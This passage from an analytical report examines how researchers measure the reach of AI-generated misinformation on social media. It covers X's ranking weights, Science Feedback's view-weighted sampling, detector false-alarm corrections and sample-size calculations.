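
The thief image did far better once politicians posted it, which fits the view that reach is limited by who amplifies an image. It also shows why researchers need to count copies, as does another case in which activists turned an image into a meme that appeared in hundreds of posts. To measure the reach of an AI-generated image that people edit and upload again, a researcher would have to find every version and avoid counting the same viewers twice.

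### Views without reshares

A recommendation feed can show a post to strangers before anyone has reshared it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how this works on X and rebuilds part of the ranking system from code X published in March 2023.

Each time a user loads the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user doesn't follow. A model predicts how likely the user is to reply to, retweet or like each one, and the system adds up the predictions to get a score:

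$$S = 13.5\,p_{\text{reply}} + 1.0\,p_{\text{retweet}} + 0.5\,p_{\text{like}} + \dots$$

X puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the feed. Each score is a weighted sum of the predicted chances of different responses, and reshares are only one of these. Under the earlier weights, the chance of a reply counted 27 times as much as the same chance of a like. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the figure for replies from 13.5 to 5, but the system still adds up the predictions in the same way.

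Li and Gao used 40.3 million tweets about the US election from May to November 2024. At least half of them had no retweets, yet the median number of views was 17. Someone relying on reshare data alone would infer that only the author saw each unshared tweet.

However, these small audiences add up to very little. The tweets had a mean of 2,108 views each and about 85 billion in total. The less viewed half had at most 17 views each, so together they had at most about 340 million, or 0.4% of the total. A producer who publishes thousands of posts that do this badly will gain few views. But some tweets with no retweets may have had large audiences, and the medians and means can't show how many did.

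Comparing types of content by retweets can also be misleading. Li and Gao classified tweets by the websites they linked to, and compared tweets with the same total engagement. Tweets linking to low-credibility sites averaged 3.7 retweets and 1.6 replies, while those linking to mainstream news averaged 3.2 retweets and 2.1 replies. By retweets alone, the low-credibility tweets would seem about 16% more popular. But in a separate sample of 18,884 original tweets, not matched by engagement, low-credibility tweets averaged a third as many views as mainstream ones.

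Li and Gao argue that X's formula helps low-credibility sources because quick reactions, such as likes and retweets, can make up for a lack of replies. In their simulation, holding back tweets that seemed unlikely to draw replies or quotes reduced the low-credibility share of exposure by up to 8%. They also tried 2,083 sets of weights for the formula, and 74% of them gave low-credibility tweets more exposure relative to mainstream ones.

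The simulated ranking model was trained on far less data than X's own, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. The result is also about sources, not individual claims. When Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, the misleading ones didn't depend more on quick reactions than the others. The study doesn't identify AI-generated posts, many of which are images or videos with no link to a website. Its evidence on how X selects posts is therefore more useful here than its results on credibility.

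### Views that someone paid for

A campaign can reach a million voters with an advertisement that nobody reshares, and reshare data would record none of that reach. The gap between reach and reshares has grown with spending on AI-generated political ads in the United States, which had passed $137 million by October 2026, according to the Wesleyan Media Project.

Spending doesn't measure reach either. At a hypothetical price of $20 per thousand views, $1 million buys 50 million views. The advertiser could show the ad ten times each to 5 million voters, or 100 times each to 500,000. To calculate reach from spending, a researcher would need to know the price of a view and how often each person saw the ad.

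Researchers also can't tell from the size of a paid audience whether AI made the ad more appealing. If some viewers reshare it, the number of reshares depends partly on the ad's budget. Researchers would have to separate paid views from the rest to compare the ad with an ordinary post.

### Sampling posts by their views

Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* covers posts from 17 March to 13 April 2025 on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The second measurement, for October 2025, used nearly the same method:

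1. Fact-checkers chose about 100 search terms per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "Zelensky". The others were terms that often appear in misleading posts, such as "vaccine side effects", or that appear mostly in them, such as "climate scam".
2. Researchers collected posts containing these terms. For the second measurement, they gathered about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views. European law lets researchers request public data, but only LinkedIn supplied the random sample they asked for.
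3. They used a language model to remove irrelevant posts, such as celebrity gossip.
4. They drew 500 posts per platform and country at random, with each post's chance of selection in proportion to its views.
5. A fact-checker labelled each post, and a second fact-checker independently labelled a fifth of them. The two agreed 85% of the time.

The fourth step turns a sample of posts into an estimate of what people see. If post $i$ has $v_i$ views, its chance of selection on each draw is $v_i$ divided by the total views of all posts. The expected share of misinformation in the sample is therefore

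$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{misinformation}} v_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

which is misinformation's share of all views. Imagine 900 accurate posts with 1,000 views each and 100 false posts with 3,000 views each. Only 10% of the posts are false, but they have 300,000 of the 1.2 million views, or 25%. In a sample of 500 posts drawn this way, fact-checkers would expect to find about 125 false ones.

This method counts views from reshares, recommendations and searches without showing which produced each view, so it can't identify amplifiers. It also measures views rather than people. If 25% of views go to misinformation, every user may be seeing one false post in four, or a quarter of users may be seeing only false posts.

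### How much of the misinformation was AI-generated

Science Feedback added a measure of AI-generated content in October 2025. The last column of the table multiplies the two columns before it.

| Platform | Misinformation, spring 2025 | Misinformation, October 2025 (95% confidence interval) | AI-generated share of that misinformation | AI-generated misinformation as a share of the posts compared |
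|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 24% | 6.0% |
| Facebook | 13% | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 7% | 1.0% |
| YouTube | 8% | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 11% | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 0% | 0% |

The comparison covers posts that fact-checkers labelled as misinformation, credible or unverifiable (mostly opinion). It excludes abusive posts and "borderline" posts that support a misleading narrative without making a false claim. These were common on TikTok, and adding them to the total would lower its misinformation figure from 25% to about 19% and its AI-generated misinformation figure from 6% to about 4.5%.

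The figures for TikTok and YouTube rose between the two measurements, while most of the others changed little. But the researchers gained a new source of data for those two platforms in the second round, which could explain some of the rise.

The AI figures cover only images and videos, because fact-checkers can rarely recognise AI-generated text by eye. This may partly explain the low share on X, where many posts are text. Health was the most common subject, making up 57% of AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube.

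One YouTube video showed an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro", in a white coat, claiming that honey can raise testosterone. It had 61,700 views on a channel with 27,800 subscribers. Even if every subscriber watched it once, more than half the views came from other people or from repeat viewing. Those viewers could have found the video through a feed or a search, without anyone sharing it.

Only 16.5% of the AI-generated items across all platforms carried a visible label from the platform or the creator. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These make sense as shares of all the AI-generated items, and would fit a total of 109 items, of which 18 had labels: 15 on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube. Science Feedback describes them as the share labelled on each platform, which can't be right because the overall rate can't be higher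 than the highest platform's rate.

If so, TikTok's own rate was higher than 14%, since not all 109 items were on TikTok. The overall rate is also uncertain, because with 18 labels among 109 items, sampling error alone gives a range of about 11% to 25%. Still, anyone who relied on visible labels to find AI-generated misinformation would have missed most of it.

### The misinformation premium

Science Feedback also compared accounts that repeatedly share misinformation with credible ones, such as established news outlets. It classed an account as low-credibility if fact-checkers found at least two of its posts false or misleading. For each group, it calculated the average number of interactions (likes, comments and shares) per post per 1,000 followers. It then divided the low-credibility group's average by the credible group's to get the "misinformation premium".

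Views for individual posts were available on three platforms, so the premium can be calculated from views as well.

| Platform | Interactions per post per 1,000 followers: low-credibility | High-credibility | Neither | Premium by interactions | Premium by views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 8.0 | 0.7 | 3.0 | About 11 | About 5 |
| X | 11.9 | 1.3 | 18.1 | About 10 | About 5 |
| TikTok | 27.0 | 12.7 | 38.2 | About 2 | About 2 |

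For their size, low-credibility accounts on X had about ten times the interactions of credible accounts but only five times the views, so their posts drew about twice as many interactions per view. Estimating views from interactions at one fixed rate would therefore double low-credibility accounts' apparent advantage in views. The gap on YouTube is similar, though an appendix to the report puts their advantage in interactions there at 8 times instead of 11.

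A high premium doesn't mean a larger audience. An account with 10,000 followers and 100 interactions per post gets 10 interactions per 1,000 followers, while an account with a million followers and 1,000 interactions per post gets one per 1,000. The smaller account has a premium of ten, but the larger one gets ten times as many interactions per post. On X, the low-credibility accounts averaged 115,000 followers and the credible ones about a million.

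Small accounts also tend to get more interactions per follower, whatever they post. When Science Feedback compared accounts of similar size, the premium on YouTube ranged from about 2.4 to 6.6. On TikTok it disappeared except among the largest accounts (360,000 to 2.6 million followers). On X it persisted in every size group.

Science Feedback treats the premium as a sign that algorithms amplify misleading content, but the "neither" column gives a reason to doubt this. It covers accounts that fit neither group, many of which mainly post opinion. On X, TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn, these accounts had even more interactions per follower than the low-credibility ones. The premium on those platforms may therefore reflect how little people react to conventional news more than any special appeal of misinformation. People may also follow a news outlet without much interest in reacting to its posts,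 in which case the algorithm would be responding to a difference that already existed.

### Why these figures don't describe whole feeds

The study covered five subjects, all prone to misinformation. If they accounted for 10% of TikTok views and the other 90% contained no misinformation, the share of misinformation on TikTok would fall from 25% to 2.5% of all views, and the share of AI-generated misinformation would fall from 6% to 0.6%. The true figures depend on how much time people spend on these subjects and how much misinformation there is about everything else, and the study didn't measure either.

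Fact-checkers dropped an ambiguous or misinformation-related search term if they found no widely viewed misinformation in its first 20 results. This helped them find relevant posts, but it probably raised the share of misinformation in the data. The confidence intervals account for sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of terms. Both rounds used much the same terms, so the comparison over time is more reliable than either percentage.

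The data largely left out small accounts on Facebook and Instagram. It covered Facebook pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers, verified Facebook profiles with at least 25,000 followers, and Instagram accounts that were verified or had at least 25,000 followers. The Facebook count could have missed a content farm that spread its posts across hundreds of small pages, even if those pages had a large combined audience.

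Averages across four countries also hide large differences. In October 2025, misinformation made up about 39% of the TikTok posts compared in France but about 17% in Spain. Even the national figures may include foreign audiences, because a public view count doesn't show where the viewers live. A French-language video could get many of its views from people in Belgium or Senegal.

### Full Fact's 112 examples

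Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, studies harm rather than prevalence. It examines 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation from 1 January 2025 to 31 March 2026, including videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots.

The researchers judged that 94 of the 112 items (84%) left people with a substantially false or misleading understanding, while the other 18 were inaccurate only in a narrow sense. They also judged that 46 (41%) could cause or contribute to specific harms, such as financial loss through scams, damage to health or social unrest, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. These judgements don't show that any of the 46 actually harmed anyone.

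Full Fact describes the collection as a snapshot of examples, not an exhaustive sample. The examples can show that AI-generated misinformation takes many forms and that some of it could be dangerous. But we can't conclude from them that 41% of all AI-generated misinformation in the UK is potentially harmful, because fact-checkers may be more likely to notice harmful items than harmless ones. Full Fact also writes that people in the UK are seeing more AI-generated misinformation than ever before. That may well be true, but establishing a trend would require an earlier collection to compare with this one.

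The collection's tens of millions of views are also a limited guide to what people see. Even 60 million would be fewer than one per UK resident over 15 months, but the total leaves out every item that isn't in the collection.

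## How errors in identifying AI-generated content distort the figures

To measure how much of what people see is AI-generated, researchers first have to identify the AI-generated posts, and every method gets some posts wrong. When AI-generated posts are rare, even a small error rate on ordinary posts can lead to more posts being flagged wrongly than correctly. In the 2024 study of election posts on X, such errors could account for about three in ten of the images counted as AI-generated, and for an unknown share of the texts.

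### Four ways to find AI-generated posts

Labels from platforms would be the simplest guide, but most AI-generated posts don't carry one. Researchers mainly use four other methods.

| Method | Main strength | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detectors | Can check millions of posts, including ones nobody has complained about | Output from newer generators, and most short texts |
| User notes | Find misleading posts that many people saw | Posts that few people saw or that nobody doubted |
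| Fact-checkers | Give careful verdicts on single items | Most posts, and AI-generated text that they can't recognise by eye |
| AI companies' records | Can show that a particular model wrote a text | Other companies' models, open models, and posts the company can't match to its records |

User notes lead researchers to posts that were already popular. The 556 tweets with synthetic images or videos that Corsi and colleagues found through Community Notes had over 1.5 billion views, an average of about 2.7 million each. A keyword search of the notes alone would also have missed many AI-generated images in CONVEX, the large dataset of posts with notes, because about 40% of the notes on such images didn't explicitly mention AI.

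False narratives peak after about 1.5 days, while fact-checkers take a median of about 4.5 days to publish, according to *Predicting narrative virality on social media streams for pre-peak misinformation triage* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2026). By the time a fact-check appears, the person who posted a clip may have deleted it, along with its view count.

AI companies' records are the most reliable evidence that AI wrote a particular post, but the selected cases that OpenAI and Anthropic publish can't be used to estimate what share of a platform's posts is AI-generated.

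Only detectors can check a whole collection of posts, and they work poorly on short texts. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd*, studied 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. To limit false alarms, they counted a comment as AI-generated only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 0.99, and they excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens (words or parts of words). The length rule alone reduced the number of comments from 38 million to 9 million. An operation that posts one-line replies would not appear in the remaining data.

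Comments flagged as AI-generated peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers, in February 2023, and at 1.3% in r/politics. The 0.99 figure is the detector's confidence score, not a measured error rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human comments, most of the r/politics peak would be false alarms.

### What an F1 score of 0.96 means

Two rates describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of AI-generated posts that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-made posts that it doesn't flag. A detector with 96% specificity wrongly flags 4% of human-made posts.

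For their 2024 study, Chen and colleagues reported an F1 score of 0.96 for both of their detectors. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged posts that really are AI-generated:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The image detector, GPT-4o, was tested on 1,200 AI-generated images and 1,200 others. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 96%, it would flag 1,152 of the AI-generated images and 48 of the others. Precision would be 1,152 out of 1,200, or 96%, and F1 would be 0.96. A detector with 100% sensitivity and about 92% specificity would also have an F1 of 0.96, as would one with about 92% sensitivity and 100% specificity. We therefore can't tell from F1 alone how often the detector raises false alarms.

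Precision also depends on how common AI-generated posts are. Half the test images were AI-generated. If only 100 of 10,000 collected posts are AI-generated, a detector that still has 96% sensitivity and specificity will flag 96 of them, plus 396 of the other 9,900. About four out of five flagged posts will be false alarms.

AI-generated faces are so rare among profile pictures that even a small error rate can badly distort the count. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) reports 7,723 AI-generated faces among 14,989,385 Twitter profile images, or 0.052%. A detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 15,000 real pictures in a collection of that size, nearly twice as many as the study found. The researchers used a series of checks instead of a single detector.

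### Correcting the share of images

The share of posts that a detector flags has two parts: AI-generated posts that it catches and other posts that it flags by mistake. If $p$ is the true share of AI-generated posts, then

$$\text{observed share} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{\text{observed share} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

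The numerator subtracts the share of posts that the detector would wrongly flag if none were AI-generated. The denominator adjusts for AI-generated posts that the detector misses, and for the fact that only human-made posts can be wrongly flagged.

Chen and colleagues' detector flagged 12.33% of images. If we assume 96% for both sensitivity and specificity, the true share is

$$p = \frac{0.1233 - 0.04}{0.96 + 0.96 - 1} = \frac{0.0833}{0.92} \approx 9.1\%$$

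About 30% of the flagged images would then be false alarms.

The 96% is only an illustration, because the test images didn't come from the election posts. The ordinary images came from LAION-400M, a general collection of web images, and most of the AI-generated images came from pages where people share pictures made with DALL-E or Midjourney. Campaign posters and heavily edited memes may be harder to classify. GPT-4o also gave no usable answer for about 9.5% of the election images, in some cases probably because of sensitive content, and the researchers excluded those images.

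People later checked 2,000 images by hand for the study's published version. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, report that this check found a false positive rate of 6.5% and a false negative rate of 1.6%. Researchers use these terms in more than one way, and the difference matters here:

- If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 6.5% of ordinary images and missed 1.6% of AI-generated ones, the corrected share is about 6.3%.
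- If 6.5% of the flagged images were ordinary and 1.6% of the unflagged ones were AI-generated, the corrected share is about 12.9%.

The same check therefore supports a figure either half the size of the original or slightly larger than the original, depending on what the percentages are shares of.

Comparing two detectors doesn't show which one is wrong when they disagree. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 340 images from the 2024 study, half of which Chen and colleagues had labelled AI-generated. The model agreed with 78.3% of the labels. It missed about a third of the images labelled AI-generated and flagged about 10% of the others. Yet when Gueorguieva and colleagues used it on 104,562 images from American political candidates, it flagged only 6.1%. If its false alarm rate had been 10% there too, it would have flagged at least 10% of them. Either the candidates'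 images were easier to classify, or some of the 2024 labels were wrong.

### Why the share of texts can't be recovered

For text, the same correction puts the true share of AI-generated tweets at about −2.9%, which is impossible. The text detector flagged 1.37% of tweets, but with 96% specificity it would have flagged about 4% even if people had written every tweet.

So the detector must have raised fewer false alarms on the election tweets than we assumed. Specificity was at least 98.63%, even if every flagged tweet was a false alarm. This fits an F1 score of 0.96 if sensitivity was a little lower, at about 94%.

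Small differences in specificity above that minimum change the answer a great deal. The table keeps sensitivity at 96%.

| Specificity | True share of AI-generated tweets |
|---|---|
| 98.63% | 0% |
| 99.0% | 0.4% |
| 99.5% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 1.4% |

The true share could also be higher than 1.4% if the detector missed many AI-generated tweets. Chen and colleagues created their AI-generated test tweets by asking four models to rewrite human tweets from 2020. An operator in 2024 might have used another model or edited the output before posting it.

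*AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* compared posts by nine open-weight models with human posts from three platforms, and found that even the most advanced models remained distinguishable from people. But a detector that distinguishes the two groups well on average can still wrongly flag too many human posts to measure an AI-generated share of 1%.

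### How false alarms hide concentration

In this invented example, 1,000 people post 20 times each. Ten of them post only AI-generated content, 200 posts in all, and nobody else posts any. Eight of those ten, or 0.8% of all 1,000 people, therefore post 80% of the AI-generated content.

A detector with 100% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags all 200 AI-generated posts, along with about 400 of the other 19,800. If those 400 false alarms fall on 400 different people, the researcher has 600 flagged posts. It takes 290 people to account for 80% of them: the ten real producers and 280 people who posted nothing AI-generated. The researcher would report that 29% of people posted 80% of the AI-generated content, when the true figure is 0.8%.

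False alarms may have had a similar effect in the 2024 study, which found that AI-generated content was less concentrated than fake news had been. People who shared images averaged about six each. If everyone had shared exactly six real images, a detector with a 4% false alarm rate would have flagged at least one image from about 22% of them. Chen and colleagues flagged at least one from 23% of the people who shared images. Because some people actually share far more than others, false alarms would have affected fewer than 22%. Still, many of the 88,045 people counted as sharing AI-generated images may not have shared any.

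La Cava and colleagues found, using their stricter rule, that a small fraction of users often accounted for much of the AI-generated text on Reddit. We would expect this if false alarms make sharing look more widespread, though Reddit and X may also differ.

False alarms also shrink the measured difference in reach between AI-generated and other content. If AI-generated images average 2,000 views and others average 1,000, a flagged group in which 30% are false alarms will average 1,700. The researcher would see a 70% advantage instead of 100%.

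### Detectors get worse as generators improve

Chrysidis and colleagues tested six models on about 21,700 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025. CONVEX classed half of the images as AI-generated, and the other half were real images that it classed as miscaptioned. Three of the models were specialised image detectors. The other three were vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that can interpret both pictures and text.

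| Model | Type | AI-generated images flagged | Real images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Specialised | 41% | 25% |
| RINE | Specialised | 53% | 31% |
| BFree | Specialised | 53% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Vision-language | 70% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Vision-language | 52% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | Vision-language | 55% | 15% |

These results are far worse than an F1 score of 0.96. A hand check agreed with only 91% of the AI-generated labels and 92% of the miscaptioned ones, so some of the apparent errors may be labeling mistakes, but these can't explain most of the gap.

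The detectors' sensitivity fell between early 2023 and late 2025, while the false alarm rate stayed fairly stable. RINE's sensitivity dropped from 75% to 39%, BFree's from 71% to 42%, and Gemma's from 82% to 62%. Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the decline to newer generators, whose images contain fewer of the flaws that detectors learned to recognise.

A researcher who used one detector throughout could therefore mistake a rise in AI-generated images for a decline. Suppose such images rose from 10% to 20% of a platform's images over this period, and RINE's false alarm rate stayed at its average of 30.5%. RINE would flag 35.0% of all images at the start and 32.3% at the end.

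Correcting for these errors also becomes harder as sensitivity falls. With RINE's late 2025 figures, the formula's denominator is only about 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in the false alarm rate would change the estimated true share by about ten points.

User notes aren't a fully independent check on detectors, because some volunteers link to answers from Grok or ChatGPT as evidence that an image is AI-generated. If Grok wrongly calls a real photograph AI-generated and a volunteer repeats this in a note, a researcher who checks Grok against the notes will count the mistake as a correct detection.

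### Looking for campaigns instead of single posts

Looking for similar messages no longer works well against campaigns written by language models, as Grimme, Pohl and colleagues explain in *Lost in Transformation*.

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) ran detectors on individual messages, then combined the results by time, user and topic to look for unusual clusters. To test the method, he used GPT to write messages and inserted them into real streams of posts. The method recovered clear patterns from these artificial campaigns. The strongest detector was based on RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often train to classify text.

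Combining a detector's results across many posts helps reveal campaigns because random false alarms scatter, while a campaign's posts tend to cluster. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human posts, an hour with 100 human posts on one topic should produce about two false alarms. The chance of ten or more is about 1 in 29,000. Ten flagged posts in that hour would therefore be a strong sign of a campaign, even if the researcher couldn't be sure about any one of them. But a researcher who searched 100,000 such hours would still expect about three of them to have ten or more false alarms by chance.

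False alarms can also cluster for innocent reasons. For example, if a candidate's supporters all paste the same press release and the detector mistakes its stiff prose for AI-generated text, it will flag every copy.

When Grimme applied the method to posts about the 2024 US election, he found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and signs of coordination across users, time periods and topics. Unlike in the tests, nobody knew which of these posts were AI-generated. The clusters are good places to look for campaigns, but they don't show what share of all posts was AI-generated.

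### Checks that would make the figures more reliable

The most useful check is to classify a random sample of the posts under study by hand. *State-sponsored agenda setting*, for example, measured how often posts accused Ukraine's president of corruption. GPT-4o mini classified 40,000 posts, and two assistants independently coded 299 of them by hand. Of the posts the model classified as supporting the accusation, 86.7% did (its precision), but it found only 58.0% of all the posts that supported the accusation (its sensitivity).

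With those two figures, the correction is simple:

$$\text{true share} = \text{observed share} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{sensitivity}}$$

Here the ratio is about 1.5, so if the model put 10% of posts in this category, the best estimate of the true share would be 15%. A sample of 299 leaves a wide margin of error, and a sample for AI-generated tweets would have to be much larger because they are rare.

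Hand-checking works less well for text because people often can't tell whether it is AI-generated. But researchers can measure false alarms by running a detector on posts from before ChatGPT's release, when nearly all were human-written. Chen and colleagues' test set included 3,000 tweets from 2020. The number that their detector wrongly flagged would be more informative than its F1 score, and a million older tweets would give a much more precise false-alarm rate. Researchers could estimate the share of AI-generated posts that a detector catches by testing it on posts that OpenAI or Anthropic has matched to its own models' output.

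Another option is to treat human judgements as fallible too. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach* estimates error rates for both automatic classifiers and human annotators from their results on the same tweets. Its subject was public health, but researchers could do the same with detectors, notes and fact-checkers. In its simplest form, the analysis assumes that the methods err independently, which isn't true of notes that cite Grok.

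When estimating views, researchers should also check the most viewed posts by hand. If a detector wrongly flags one real video with 10 million views, that mistake adds more to the total than 9,000 correctly flagged videos with 1,000 views each.

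## What a measurement of reach should record

To find out whether AI changes how far disinformation spreads, researchers would have to follow AI-generated false posts and similar human-made ones from when they first appear, and record who saw each post and how it reached them. Researchers already have the methods for this, but platforms hold most of the data.

### Choosing what to compare

The researcher should pick false posts at random from everything that appears on a platform in a fixed period. Picking them from fact-checks or user notes would leave out most of the posts that nobody noticed. For each AI-generated post, the researcher looks for a human-made one that makes the same claim in the same format, posted in the same week by an account with a similar following. Some posts will be wrongly labeled as AI-generated or human-made, so the researcher has to estimate error rates from a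 hand-checked sample.

This comparison shows whether an AI-generated post spreads further than a similar human-made one, but it can hide other advantages of AI. A content farm that used to write text posts may now use AI to make videos, and comparing those with human-made videos leaves out any reach it gained by switching from text. Matching posts by follower count leaves out the effect of any followers that AI helped an account attract.

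A second comparison should therefore record each producer's total audience before and after it adopted AI, and compare the change with that of similar producers that didn't adopt it. The study of the Russian-linked site DC Weekly compared the site's output before and after it adopted AI, but not its audience.

For every post, the researcher should record:

| What to record | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
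| Views and unique viewers after 1, 7 and 30 days | Counting repeat views as extra people, or losing the figures when someone deletes the post |
| Share of views due to the top accounts, and to the top operators | Overlooking an operator who spreads posts across many accounts |
| Route of each view: followers, reshares, recommendation, search or advertising | Assuming that nobody saw a post without reshares, or that a paid audience shows appeal |
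| Who or what first gave the post a large audience | Crediting the original poster, or a celebrity who arrived late |
| Countries of the producer, the amplifiers and the viewers | Counting a foreign-run page as domestic |
| How many times each person saw posts from the same campaign | Overlooking a small group with heavy exposure |

Anyone reporting the share due to the top accounts should state which group of accounts they are a fraction of. In the 2024 study of X, the accounts that posted most of the AI-generated texts were a small share of the sample but a majority of the accounts that had posted any such texts.

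To decide who first gave a post a large audience, the researcher needs a rule, such as crediting whichever source supplied most of the first 10,000 viewers. Suppose a recommendation feed shows the dam clip to 50,000 people overnight, and the radio presenter reshares it in the morning. This rule credits the feed, although reshare data would suggest that the presenter made the clip popular. If the presenter had reshared it before the feed picked it up, the presenter would get the credit, even if the feed eventually supplied most of the views. That order would rule out the feed having prompted the presenter to reshare the clip, but it wouldn't prove that the presenter caused the feed to pick it up.

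### Three campaigns with three rankings

In this invented example, a content farm publishes thousands of short clips, a partisan network posts to its loyal followers, and a third producer makes four fake news clips. A television presenter shares one of those four.

| Campaign | Posts | Engagement | Views | Unique viewers | Views per viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | 5,000 | 6,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 | 3 |
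| Partisan network | 300 | 90,000 | 3,000,000 | 60,000 | 50 |
| Fake news clips | 4 | 10,000 | 2,400,000 | 2,000,000 | 1.2 |

The content farm ranks first by number of posts, the partisan network by engagement, and the fake news clips by unique viewers. The partisan network would also rank first by total views, although it reached the fewest people.

Researchers have to count unique viewers across the whole campaign. Adding up the viewers of each content farm clip would count anyone who watched several clips more than once, and could give a total as high as 600,000.

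The route helps to explain these figures. If the content farm's views came from recommendations, it reached 200,000 people without any amplifier, which is what we would expect if AI changes who spreads content. But it needed 5,000 clips to reach them, an average of 40 people per clip. The fake news clips averaged 500,000 people each, nearly all of whom may have come through the presenter.

### Reach multiplied by effect

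Researchers can't tell from reach alone whether it is worse for 60,000 people to see a campaign 50 times each or for 2 million to see it about once. They also need to know how each view affects the viewer.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined the two in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, published in *Science* in 2024. They studied 13,206 links about vaccines from the rollout of the first Covid-19 vaccines in 2021, when Facebook had roughly 233 million users in the United States. According to AAAS's *Studied on social media*, a press release from the journal's publisher, they used lab experiments, crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate each link's effect. In simplified form, the calculation is

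$$\text{total effect} = \sum_i \text{views}_i \times \text{effect per view}_i$$

Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered people's intention to get vaccinated more per view than unflagged links did, but few people saw the flagged links. Unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the total effect of flagged content.

Much of the unflagged content was accurate but misleading. One *Chicago Tribune* story reported that a doctor had died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination and that officials were investigating. There was no evidence that the vaccine had caused the death. Nearly 55 million people saw the story on Facebook. It had more than six times as many views as all the flagged content combined, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota.

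Content with much less effect per view can still have more total effect if it gets enough views. For example, if flagged content had three times the effect per view of unflagged content, but unflagged content got 138 times as many views, unflagged content would have 46 times the total effect.

A study of AI-generated content that included only posts fact-checkers had rated false could measure those posts' reach correctly and still miss most of the harm. Researchers should also sample posts that are accurate but misleading, such as a true story about a rare death with an AI-generated picture of a crowded morgue.

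The AAAS press release refers to vaccine "uptake", but the study estimated intentions, and people don't always do what they intend. People may also pay more attention to a headline in an experiment than they would while scrolling on a phone.

Researchers using this method also have to decide how much repeat views count. If every view has the same effect, the partisan network in the example has more impact than the fake news clips, with 3 million views against 2.4 million. If only a person's first view has any effect, the clips have about 33 times the impact of the network. The actual effect of repeat views is probably somewhere in between, so researchers need to know how many people saw a campaign once, twice or 50 times.

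### How many posts to check

Suppose producers publish a million AI-generated false posts. A thousand of them get a million views each, and the rest get 100 views each. The average is about 1,100 views, which describes neither group. The first group is 0.1% of the posts but gets 91% of the views.

A researcher who randomly samples 1,000 of these posts has a 37% chance of finding no hits, and would then report an average of 100 views. One hit would raise the average to about 1,100, and two to about 2,100.

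This is a serious problem for comparing AI-generated posts with human-made ones. Suppose views of human-made posts follow the same pattern, and the researcher checks 1,000 of each. There is a 46% chance that one sample will contain at least one hit and the other none. That sample's average views will then be at least 11 times the other's, even though the two kinds of post do equally well.

If a share $q$ of posts are hits, the chance that a random sample of $n$ posts contains none is

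$$(1-q)^n$$

For a 95% chance of catching at least one hit, $n$ has to be about $3/q$, which is 3,000 posts if one in 1,000 is a hit and 30,000 if one in 10,000 is.

Catching one hit isn't enough to estimate total views. If a sample is expected to contain $k$ hits, the estimate of their total views has a relative standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 3,000 posts and three expected hits, that is 58%. Reducing it to 10% would require 100 expected hits, or a sample of 100,000 posts.

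Science Feedback asked six platforms for random samples of 200,000 posts per language. Even samples of that size could contain too few AI-generated hits. If 1% of the posts were AI-generated misinformation, that would be 2,000 posts, of which only about two would be hits.

If the platform supplies view counts for every post, the researcher can get a much better estimate by checking all the most viewed posts and a random sample of the others. In the example, checking the 1,000 hits and 2,000 other posts would count 91% of the views exactly and give a good estimate of the rest. In practice, the researcher wouldn't know in advance which posts were false and AI-generated, so they would have to check more than 1,000 popular posts.

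Weighting the sample by views, as Science Feedback did, also includes the hits, which would make up about nine in ten of the selected posts in this example. But it would select few ordinary posts, and researchers need those to estimate how likely a new post is to be picked up.

Besides the average, researchers should report the median and the share of posts that pass a fixed threshold, such as 100,000 views.

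### What European law lets researchers request

Researchers used to get a lot of public data through platforms' own tools. But X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

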